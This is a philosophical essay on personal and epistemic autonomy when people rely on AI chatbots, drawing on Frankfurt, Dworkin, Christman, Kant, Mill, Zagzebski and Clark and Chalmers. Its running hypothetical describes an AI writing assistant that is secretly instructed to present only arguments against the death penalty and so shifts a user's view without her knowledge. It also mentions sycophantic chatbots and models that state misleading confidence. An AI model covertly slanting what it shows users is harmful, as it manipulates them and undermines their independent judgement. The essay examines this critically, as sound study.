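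But the argument doesn't show which outside causes are harmless. A brainwashed person's beliefs have outside causes, and so do those of someone who has read a good book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives an analogy. Jones is on a subway train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people, and he takes the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, people can't avoid absorbing ideas from others, but that doesn't excuse every way of putting ideas into their heads.

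### A change of mind about the death penalty

Suppose Nora mildly supports the death penalty. She writes a post about it with an AI assistant that someone has secretly instructed to oppose it. The assistant suggests accurate sentences about wrongful convictions, costs and cruelty, but nothing in favour of the death penalty. Nora accepts some of them, rewrites others and ends up mildly opposed. She calls the suggestions balanced and says she is glad to have thought the matter through. A week later, a researcher tells her about the secret instruction.

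Nora's reaction is realistic, since most people in the experiments with slanted assistants didn't notice the slant. But her case concerns only one opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), someone can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy over one thing, as with a smoker who can't quit. A theory of autonomy also has to count most adults as autonomous in the basic sense, or it would justify others in running their lives. So the problem is whether this view is Nora's own, not whether she has stopped governing herself.

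### Endorsing one's own motives

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of that craving is a second-order desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

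Frankfurt compares two drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, so when he takes the drug, the craving moves him against his will. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He couldn't stop if he tried, but he takes the drug of his own free will because he is moved by the desire he wants to be moved by. Frankfurt later added that the person must be satisfied with this higher-order desire, the desire about which desire moves him. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains being satisfied as having no aversion of a still higher order to that desire.

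How the desire arose makes no difference. In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict. That person and the addict may then both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning it on.

Nora wants to see the death penalty abolished, and she wants this desire to guide her vote. Under Frankfurt's theory, the desire is therefore her own, regardless of who instructed the assistant. The theory works less well for her belief that the penalty is wrong. Believing something means thinking it is true, so people approve of nearly all their beliefs, even if they have been brainwashed.

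The standard objection is that a second-order volition is just another desire. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why it should have any special claim to represent the person, who may not care which of their second-order desires wins. Adding a third-order desire raises the same problem. Frankfurt replies that someone can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary, and points out that commitment, rather than the levels of desire, would then determine which desires are the person's own.

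Watson distinguishes what people want from what they value, which is roughly the aims and principles they would defend when calm and not deceiving themselves. He notes that a desire can make its object seem worthwhile only while the desire lasts. Something similar could happen to Nora if the suggestions mainly made one side's arguments easier to recall. If she opposed the death penalty on Tuesday and supported it again by Friday without having learned anything new, Tuesday's opinion would hardly be one of her values, however sincerely she endorsed it.

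### How the endorsement came about

Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, agrees with Frankfurt that people must identify with what motivates them, but adds that they must come to do so in the right way. As Vice sets out the two conditions, authenticity requires a person to identify with their desires, goals and values, and procedural independence requires that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin avoids Frankfurt's endless levels of desire by examining how the reflection happened instead of looking for a further desire above it.

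Hypnosis would violate procedural independence, but good teaching would not. Dworkin recognised that the cases in between require a way to distinguish influences that subvert people's ability to reflect from those that improve it, without simply listing the ones we dislike. The usual objection is that this distinction is most of what a theory of autonomy was supposed to explain.

Nora's assistant taught her real arguments, but it also interrupted her thinking and left out half the debate. The interruption and omission seem more important here, because she assessed her new view using the same arguments that had changed it, which had been selected without her knowledge. Her endorsement is therefore poor evidence that she would have reached the view by her own reflection.

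In later work, Dworkin put more weight on the capacity to reflect on one's motives and change them. Nora still has this capacity, since nothing prevents her from reading the other side tomorrow. But Vice objects that a capacity someone never uses gives them no real control over their life. This seems true of particular opinions too. If Nora never examined her new view, her ability to do so can't be what made it hers.

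### Would she have resisted?

John Christman's theory, published in 1991, is more openly about history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention;
- they didn't fail to resist because of something that inhibits self-reflection;
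- their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman later put the test in terms of alienation, and Quante (2012) examines this version in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*. Roughly, an attitude is a person's own if they wouldn't feel estranged from it and reject it after reflecting on how they came to have it.

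These tests can give different results. At the start of the session, Nora supported the death penalty, and she might have turned the assistant off if she had seen its instructions. A week later she opposes the death penalty and may be grateful to the assistant for showing her she was wrong. But her gratitude comes partly from the opinion whose origin is in doubt, so relying only on her present view means judging the assistant's influence partly by its own effects. Relying only on what she would have said at the start has a different problem, because she could then reject any new opinion just for conflicting with her old one.

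Telling people about the slant may not be enough either, since it didn't reduce the shift in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment. The notice alone gave those writers little to reflect on, so we can't yet conclude that they had accepted the influence and made it their own. A fairer version of Christman's test would be to show Nora the missing arguments and ask for her opinion again a few weeks later.

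One objection is that people sometimes resist good influences. A racist might have walked out of a lecture if he had realised it was changing his mind. His new view would fail the 1991 test even though he got it from sound evidence. The opposite problem is that a strict upbringing can teach someone never to resist. Christman's second condition is meant to exclude such cases, but applying it means deciding which influences inhibit reflection, which is Dworkin's problem again. Mele also notes that the third condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told Mele that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present.

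### Responding to reasons

Frankfurt and Dworkin place no limits on what an autonomous person may want or believe. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, contrasts such formal accounts with those that make autonomy depend, at least partly, on the ability to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to one's choices and attitudes. On a simple version of this idea, Nora's view is her own if it depends on her reasons. For example, if she learned that the figures on wrongful convictions were false, she should become less sure.

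Nora does well by this standard, because she read accurate arguments and changed her mind. The trouble is that someone else chose which arguments she read. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the good arguments are evenly divided and that 80% of them are against the death penalty. She then sees four, all against. If she assumes that they are a random sample, her belief in the 80% figure should become

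0.8⁴ / (0.8⁴ + 0.5⁴) ≈ 0.87

If she knows that the assistant will only show arguments against, she would expect to see four of them either way, and her belief should stay at 0.5. It rises to 0.87 only if she doesn't know how the arguments were chosen, as with the sycophantic chatbot's number sequences.

This calculation also shows that when the researcher tells Nora about the bias, she should give up whatever confidence came from thinking that nearly all the arguments pointed one way. She can keep what she learned from the arguments themselves, because executing an innocent person is just as terrible even if a biased suggestion brought it up. Real writers don't seem to separate the two so neatly, since warning them in advance didn't reduce the shift.

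Critics object that these accounts confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well. Some philosophers call being guided by the correct reasons "orthonomy", or right rule. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* accepts that the two are connected and argues that people can govern themselves only if they are able to do it well. This is plausible if it means that someone who can't weigh evidence at all can't make up their own mind. It would go too far if it meant that an autonomous person must reach the right answer, since Nora's view of the death penalty could be wrong and still be entirely her own.

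### Autonomy with other people's help

Another group of theories takes its name from *Relational Autonomy*, a collection that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited in 2000. These theories start from people's dependence on one another, which was given in the opening argument as a reason not to worry. Baumann (2008) argues that a theory of autonomy should fit the facts of social life and describe a condition worth having. People learn to question their opinions by talking with others, and they need some confidence that their judgement counts. Relationships can strengthen or weaken both this ability and this confidence.

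To apply this to Nora, we have to look beyond her session with the assistant. Perhaps she chose it from several, knows who makes it and argues about politics with her brother every Sunday. Or perhaps her employer requires it, its instructions are secret and she has nobody to disagree with. She would be much better placed to notice and correct a slant in the first situation, even if she read the same suggestions in both.

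Vice makes a similar point with Isabel Archer in Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*. Isabel is intelligent, well-meaning and able to reflect, but on Vice's reading she fails to govern her life because another person controls her circumstances. Some relational theorists go further and argue that autonomy consists partly in freedom from other people's control.

The main objection to that stronger claim is that it would favour some ways of living over others. A woman who thought carefully before joining a strict religious order, for example, would count as non-autonomous simply because she obeyed its rules for the rest of her life. Dworkin wanted to avoid this, and held that an autonomous person could be "a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner". Relational theories are also better at explaining what helps people form their own opinions than at showing whether a particular opinion is someone's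 own.

### What makes influence manipulative

Nora might say that the assistant manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. The first is too strict if taken literally, because it would cover hypnosis, at least as films portray it, but not an ordinary guilt trip, which leaves the victim able to think.

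Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition fits the slanted assistant well. But nagging and guilt trips are forms of manipulation that are usually obvious, so manipulation doesn't always have to be hidden. Radim Belohrad answers that the intention may be hidden even when the influence isn't. A person can know that someone is making them feel guilty without knowing what that person hopes to gain.

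Hidden influence isn't always objectionable. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan mentions a psychology class that conditioned its behaviourist professor to move out of his favourite corner of the room. The students didn't make him believe anything false, but their plan worked only because he didn't notice it. Greenspan sees nothing wrong with such a trick, but thinks that in more serious cases people could reasonably resent someone secretly arranging their choices.

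Nora's case is more serious and comes closest to trickery. Whoever wrote the secret instruction led her to treat a one-sided selection as ordinary writing help, even though every sentence in it was true.

Suppose instead that nobody wrote such an instruction, and the assistant leans against the death penalty only because of its training data. Nora could see the same four arguments and make the same mistaken assumption about them. It would be odd to say that someone manipulated her, because nobody was trying to change her mind. Manipulation in the ordinary sense seems to require an aim, or at least someone who knows about the influence and doesn't care whether it misleads people. A company that discovered the lean and kept it because users liked the product would fit the second description.

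Intent matters for blame, and it also affects what happens next, because a manipulator who sees one tactic fail can try another. But intent doesn't change the evidence Nora had. A company that says it never meant to influence anyone may have a good defense against the charge of manipulation, but that doesn't show that its users' opinions are their own.

### Does feeling in control show anything?

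The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control of their writing because they could always edit the final text. They did control the text, and Nora, too, could have rejected any sentence she disliked. But she couldn't control which arguments the assistant left out, and their absence wouldn't have made writing the post feel any different.

A feeling of control is good evidence of autonomy only if people tend to lose that feeling when they lose autonomy. Writers felt in control even when an assistant was steering them, so feeling in control is weak evidence that an assistant is fair rather than slanted. A feeling of *not* being in control is more informative. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, for example, correctly feels like a bystander to his own craving.

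An influence can go unnoticed without reducing a person's autonomy. Few people remember who first convinced them that slavery was wrong, but the belief is still theirs. Nora's failure to notice the influence matters because she relied on a false assumption about the suggestions.

### Where the theories agree and where they part

Three variations help to separate the theories. In one, the assistant has no slant and suggests good arguments from both sides. In another, a friend who openly campaigns against the death penalty makes the assistant's four arguments over dinner. In the third, a man who wants Nora's signature on a petition finds out that her cousin is in prison. He hides his purpose and works on her guilt until opposing the penalty feels like the only decent thing to do. In each case, she ends up opposed and endorses her new view:

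| What changed Nora's mind | Frankfurt | Dworkin | Christman | Responding to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted assistant | Hers | Doubtful | Depends on whether she would have resisted | Hers, but from a biased sample |
| Unslanted assistant | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Open, persuasive friend | Hers | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Hidden manipulator | Hers | Not hers | Probably not hers | Not hers, if guilt replaced reasons |

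Relational theories don't fit in the table because what they imply about Nora depends on the rest of her life, though under these theories the manipulator would clearly count against her autonomy.

Influence is not a problem in itself under any of the theories. The friend's arguments are as one-sided as the assistant's, but Nora knows that he is campaigning, so she can allow for that and ask him what the other side would say. If he had pretended to be neutral, his case would look much more like the slanted assistant's. The two cases differ mainly in how open the influence is, rather than in whether it comes from a person or a machine.

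The deepest disagreement is about whether it still matters how a person came to hold a view once they endorse it. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Frankfurt's approach as structural and those of Dworkin, Christman and Mele as procedural. Procedural theories, which take that history into account, have the advantage here, because Frankfurt's approach treats an endorsed view the same whether a manipulator or a friend shaped it. But procedural theories need a rule for which histories are acceptable, and none has one that settles every case.

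Whether Nora's view is her own may depend on what she does after the researcher's visit. Vice points out that people can critically examine even beliefs that others forced on them. If Nora reads the arguments that the assistant left out, thinks them over and still opposes the death penalty, her view is hers on all four theories in the table, even though a slanted assistant prompted it. If she never reads them, her view is still hers on Frankfurt's theory, but whether it is hers on Dworkin's remains doubtful. Outside an experiment, however, a researcher is unlikely to tell her that the assistant left arguments out, so she may never have a reason to look for them.

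## Whether relying on AI is compatible with thinking for oneself

Nora didn't know that anyone had slanted her assistant, but most people who ask a chatbot a question know that they are relying on it and have chosen to. They might still lose epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's own inquiry and beliefs, including choosing whom or what to trust. They can keep it while relying on AI if they have good grounds for trusting the AI on the question at hand and would notice if those grounds failed. Both conditions are harder to meet with a general chatbot than they sound.

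### Autonomy without self-sufficiency

Nobody believes only what they have seen or worked out for themselves. People know their own date of birth only because someone told them, and a chemist who repeats every experiment still trusts the company that made her thermometer. Philosophers call what other people tell us testimony. Without it, a person would know almost nothing about history, medicine or distant countries, and would have little to think about independently.

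People also use their own judgement when they choose whom to trust. Someone who compares three mechanics, picks one for good reasons and follows her advice is thinking for themselves, even if they know nothing about gearboxes. They would not be if they followed the same advice only because it never occurred to them to question it. How much a person relies on AI therefore doesn't determine whether they think for themselves.

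### Kant and Mill on using one's own understanding

The best-known demand that people think for themselves comes from Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). He describes immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. People impose it on themselves when they have enough understanding but lack the resolve or courage to use it. His examples are a book that thinks for him, a pastor who acts as his conscience and a physician who prescribes his diet, and a chatbot can now fill all three roles.

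Kant's definition leaves room for relying on experts. A patient who accepts a doctor's advice about a dose usually lacks medical knowledge, not courage. Kant was criticizing people who could weigh the options themselves but pay someone else to avoid the effort. He also thought that a public free to argue openly would enlighten itself more easily than an individual could alone, so people can think for themselves while reasoning with others.

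In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill calls it absurd to live as if nobody had known anything before, and accepts that custom deserves some deference as evidence of what earlier people learned. But he gives three reasons not to follow custom blindly, and they also apply to a chatbot's advice. The experience behind the advice may be too narrow, or someone may have misinterpreted it. The advice may be right for most people but wrong for the person receiving it. And even if the advice is right for them, someone who follows it only because they received it gets no practice in judging or choosing.

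Better AI would weaken the first two reasons, but the third would apply even to a perfect chatbot. Mill imagines machines that build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, and thinks exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. He cares about what people become by doing things, as well as what gets done.

But Mill goes too far when he says that adopting an opinion without being convinced of its grounds is likely to weaken a person's reason. That may be true of someone who adopts all their opinions this way. But nobody has time to examine everything, and a person who lets a chatbot plan a bus journey has more time to think about how to vote. Mill's argument is much stronger against handing over judgements that a person needs to be able to make.

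### Trusting oneself and trusting an authority

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that deferring to someone can follow from trusting oneself. Roughly, the argument is this:

1. Nobody can show that their own mind is reliable without using it, so anyone who thinks at all has to trust themselves to some extent.
2. When they think carefully, they find other people with the same abilities who try just as hard to reach the truth.
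3. It would be inconsistent to trust these qualities in oneself but not in others.
4. Sometimes a person carefully judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what another person believes than by working it out alone.
5. In such a case, their trust in their own judgement gives them a reason to defer.

Zagzebski also thinks that an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them, a position called preemptionism. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) explains the "track-record" argument for it. Suppose that Ruth answers yes-or-no questions about her health correctly 70% of the time, and an AI system gets 90% right. If she always follows the system, she will be right 90% of the time. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, that falls to 80%.

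But Ruth may sometimes know something the system doesn't, just as a parent may know their child's school better than a chatbot does. She would do better to trust herself on those questions, provided she can tell which ones they are.

Lange rejects preemptionism for AI and proposes that people treat its output as one reason among others. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when there are signs of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or when they have relevant reasons that the output probably doesn't reflect. This is sensible advice, but it looks more like preemptionism with exceptions than an alternative to it, because in all other situations users defer and their own reasons make no difference to what they believe.

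### What would make an AI system worth trusting?

Zagzebski's argument depends on a similarity between people. Each person trusts their own effort to reach the truth and can recognise the same effort in others. It is doubtful that a language model makes such an effort. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises Rico Hauswald's view that AI can still be an authority in a functional sense, because the gap in knowledge between user and system resembles the gap between layperson and expert. That seems right, but trust in AI then has to rest on its results, because there is no shared human effort to support it.

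Those results must come from questions similar to the user's. A chatbot's score on a medical exam is some evidence that it can interpret Ruth's blood test. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot will give good advice when she describes her symptoms vaguely and forgets to mention one of her medicines. The company may also have replaced the model since the test.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when people sufficiently understand what it does and can't do. Most people understand a calculator this well without knowing anything about its circuits. A chatbot is much harder to understand this well because it will attempt almost any question and may be excellent at one and poor at another that looks just like it.

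Ruth also needs some way to recognise errors. A human expert may hesitate, admit that a question is outside their field or contradict themselves. Lange's claim that AI systems lack such clear signs of failure is too strong for chatbots, which sometimes express doubt, but the confidence they express can mislead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research on earlier models whose stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100% whether or not they were right. Ruth could learn from how the advice turns out, but only if she finds out. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who got no feedback didn't learn to distrust an assistant that was always wrong.

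Finally, Ruth needs answers that she can weigh against what she already knows. An answer without reasons gives her nothing to compare, but a chatbot can usually give reasons if she asks. Those reasons may not describe how the model produced its answer. She can still judge them as arguments, as she could those in an unsigned leaflet, though she may not know what they leave out.

Lange concludes that few current systems meet the conditions for authority, and that some narrow medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous testing.

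### Borrowing a conclusion or understanding it

Suppose Ruth has an irregular heartbeat and has to decide whether to take a blood thinner, which helps prevent strokes but can cause serious bleeding. A chatbot recommends the drug, and her doctor agrees. If she accepts their advice because both have proved reliable, her belief that she should take it is well founded, but she doesn't yet understand why it is right.

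She then asks the chatbot to explain, and checks its figures with her doctor. These numbers are invented for the example:

| In one year, among 1,000 people like Ruth | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 40 | 15 |
| Serious bleeds | 10 | 25 |

The drug prevents 25 strokes and causes 15 serious bleeds. If a stroke would be w times as bad for Ruth as a serious bleed, and nothing else matters to her, taking the drug is better when

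25w > 15, or w > 0.6

Ruth's mother lived for years with the effects of a stroke, and Ruth thinks a stroke would be about twice as bad as a serious bleed. She decides to take the drug. No medical expert could have told her the value of w, because it depends on what she cares about. The original recommendation must have relied on an unstated value for it, and such advice can suit most people but still be wrong for a particular person.

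Her understanding becomes more useful when the facts change. Suppose another doctor later offers her a painkiller that also makes bleeding more likely. Among people who take both, the blood thinner causes 60 extra bleeds per 1,000 instead of 15, so it is worth taking only if w is above 2.4, and hers is 2. Because she understands the original decision, she can see that the painkiller might matter and ask about it before she starts. If she had only remembered "take the blood thinner", she would have had no reason to connect the painkiller with it.

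Ruth still takes every number in the table on trust, since she can't run a clinical trial. But her understanding lets her make the decision herself, even though she relies on others for the evidence. Most people can't expect much more independence than this in medicine. Before chatbots, they often got it only if a doctor had time to explain.

A clear explanation can also make people feel they understand something when they don't. Ruth could test herself by changing one of the numbers and working out the new answer before she asks the chatbot. If she can't, she is relying on the chatbot for the explanation as well as the conclusion.

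### Could a chatbot be part of someone's mind?

The discussion so far treats Ruth and the chatbot as separate. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that the line between a person's mind and their tools isn't always clear. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too.

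Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If they are right, the notebook is part of his mind, and using it makes him no less independent than Inga is when she uses her memory.

They mention four features that make Otto's case convincing. The table applies them to two ways of using a chatbot:

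| | Otto's notebook | Notes that a user saves in a chatbot | An answer the chatbot has just generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person regularly consult it? | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Is it easily available? | Yes | Yes, while the service works | Yes, while the service works |
| Does the person automatically accept what it contains? | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Did the person consciously accept the content earlier? | Yes | Yes, if they wrote or checked it | No |

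In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of these tests unless someone was unusually reliant on computers and trusting of them. Someone who consults a chatbot on their phone dozens of times a day comes much closer to passing them. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), Clark says he expects people to get used to extending their minds with "various forms of more personalized A.I." But he is talking about stored information that is properly integrated with what the brain knows, which describes a user's own notes better than a chatbot's new answers.

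Clark has also worked on the reverse question of whether a chatbot's mind, so to speak, can be extended. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot that searches a database of 58 of Clark's publications before it answers. They concluded that the database doesn't extend the chatbot's mind, which leaves open whether a chatbot can extend its user's mind.

The chatbot's answers are new, which is a serious obstacle to counting them as things Ruth already believed. Otto wrote the address down himself, but Ruth can't have already accepted an answer the chatbot has only just generated. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that earlier acceptance is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs unconsciously. But without that condition, a trusting user would already believe whatever the chatbot was going to say, including things that would astonish them. And because the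 model chooses words partly at random, there might not be one particular answer for the user to have believed.

The extended mind theory applies better to thinking than to beliefs. Clark and Chalmers also discuss people who rearrange Scrabble tiles to find a word, and a philosopher who develops her ideas by writing. Both use the outside world to arrive at something new. Someone who argues with a chatbot, rejects half of its points and rewrites their own might be doing the same. But in a passage quoted by *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark says the organism is still "the core and currently the most active element" in extended thinking. That isn't true of a student who pastes in an essay question and submits the answer. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* for work with generative AI that falls between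 creation directed from within and a process extended into a tool.

The condition of automatic trust is also a problem because, as Margondai and colleagues point out, Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but people should check a chatbot. Users who do so fail the condition, so the chatbot is something they consult rather than part of their mind. Those who don't may meet it, but they give up the scrutiny that would make their reliance reasonable.

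The company that runs the chatbot can also change what it tells Ruth without her knowledge. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a false address that someone else had put in his notebook, and leave the question open. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* objects that technology companies already turn people's memories and habits into data for profit and manipulation. If the chatbot were part of Ruth's mind, secretly changing it would be worse, because it would be closer to tampering with her memory than to editing a book she owns.

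Even if some chatbots extend their users' minds, that wouldn't make the users autonomous. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a craving entirely inside his head, and it still makes him act against his will. The extended mind thesis is a good reply to the view that using an outside aid always reduces independence, but it can't show that a particular aid leaves people in charge of what they believe.

### How AI could make people more independent

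People who can't afford experts have often had to rely on whoever was available. A tenant who doesn't understand her lease may have to take the landlord's word for what it means. With a chatbot, she can have each clause explained, find out which ones are unusual and ask the landlord better questions. She now relies on the chatbot, but much less on someone whose interests conflict with hers. Kant complained that guardians keep people dependent by exaggerating the danger of thinking for themselves, which is harder to do when people have a cheap source of explanations.

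Translation can have a similar effect. With a chatbot, an immigrant who used to depend on a cousin to read letters from the tax office can read them alone, and can compare how newspapers in several languages report the same event. Before chatbots, few people could read the news in more than one or two languages.

AI can also supply objections that a person's friends wouldn't think of or wouldn't say aloud. Sarkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, argues that AI "should challenge, not obey". *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* suggests that a chatbot's response may lead a student to reframe a problem or reconsider an assumption. Mill wanted people to compare opposing opinions freely, and AI makes it easier to get the best case against one's own view, though people may not ask for it.

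A second source is also useful as a check on the first. Suppose that Ruth's doctor and the chatbot are each right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99

When they disagree, Ruth knows that she should ask more questions, which she wouldn't have known with only one of them.

The board game Go offers some of the best evidence that AI can improve people's own thinking. After AI overtook the top professionals in 2016, professional players appear to have made better decisions, and they played more moves that nobody had recorded before. According to Scientific American, researchers rated 5.8 million moves with the AI program KataGo, which simulated 10,000 continuations after each one. The players had to choose their moves without AI during the games, so the improvement was in their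 own ability.

The rating partly measures how much players play like an AI, and there is no comparison group of professionals who lived in a world without AI. Go players also study hard, want to win and soon find out whether they have. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop thinking once a machine can do it better. Calculators are another encouraging precedent. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills.

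### How it could make them less independent

In these examples, people still have other sources and skills of their own. But suppose Ruth asks the same chatbot about her heart, her pension, her lease, a quarrel with her sister and whom to vote for. She used to ask a different person about each. They all made mistakes, but not the same ones, and her sister might have warned her about the pension adviser. Now a single bias in the chatbot could affect the advice she gets on all these subjects, and she may even ask the chatbot whether she should trust it.

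A person who relies on a chatbot could lose her independent checks on it without noticing. If her doctor's advice came from the same model, the doctor's agreement with the chatbot would give her almost no new evidence. She might think they were 99% likely to be right when the probability was still 90%.

Ruth deferred to the chatbot because she judged it more reliable than herself. If her judgement weakens from lack of practice, she has less reason to trust the chatbot, but trusting it will feel the same. Students often learn less when AI does their practice for them. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", even though the advice was nearly always wrong. According to Margondai and colleagues, research on aviation suggests that automation leaves manual skills largely intact but weakens the abilities people need to check a machine,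 which are keeping track of a situation and working out what has gone wrong.

This can happen even if no single decision is foolish. Each time Ruth asks, the chatbot may be more reliable than she is, so by Zagzebski's argument she should defer. But after ten years, she may no longer be able to judge whether it is still more reliable. The argument applies to one belief at a time, so it misses a loss that builds up over many beliefs, which is close to Mill's third reason.

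Calculators may be a poor precedent for relying on AI. A student with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do and whether the answer makes sense. A chatbot can make both decisions and write a justification for them.

But Ruth can lose the ability to check medical advice and still have good grounds for trusting it, if independent experts keep that ability and would speak up about errors. Hardly anyone who drives over a bridge could check that it is safe, and likewise nobody thinks worse of them for relying on engineers and inspectors who can. This reasoning doesn't apply to Ruth's vote or her quarrel with her sister, because no expert could certify the answers. It also fails in medicine if the experts come to depend on the same few models.

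### Facts that would decide between the two

Both arguments can be right about different people, or about the same person on different questions, depending largely on what the chatbot replaces. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease instead of taking her landlord's word for everything has gained independence, but one who used to read her leases carefully and now reads only AI summaries may have lost some. Measuring how often each tenant uses AI would not show this difference.

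It also matters whether people can tell good answers from bad ones in the area where they rely on AI. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were already confident about a question could do this to some extent, while unsure people hardly could. The optimistic argument becomes much stronger if using AI gradually improves this ability, as studying with AI may have done for Go players, and the pessimistic argument becomes much stronger if the ability declines while people's confidence stays high.

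The third fact is how independent people's other sources remain. Ruth can't discover this by thinking harder. She would have to know whether her doctor, her newspaper and her better-informed friends reached their views separately or had all asked the same model.
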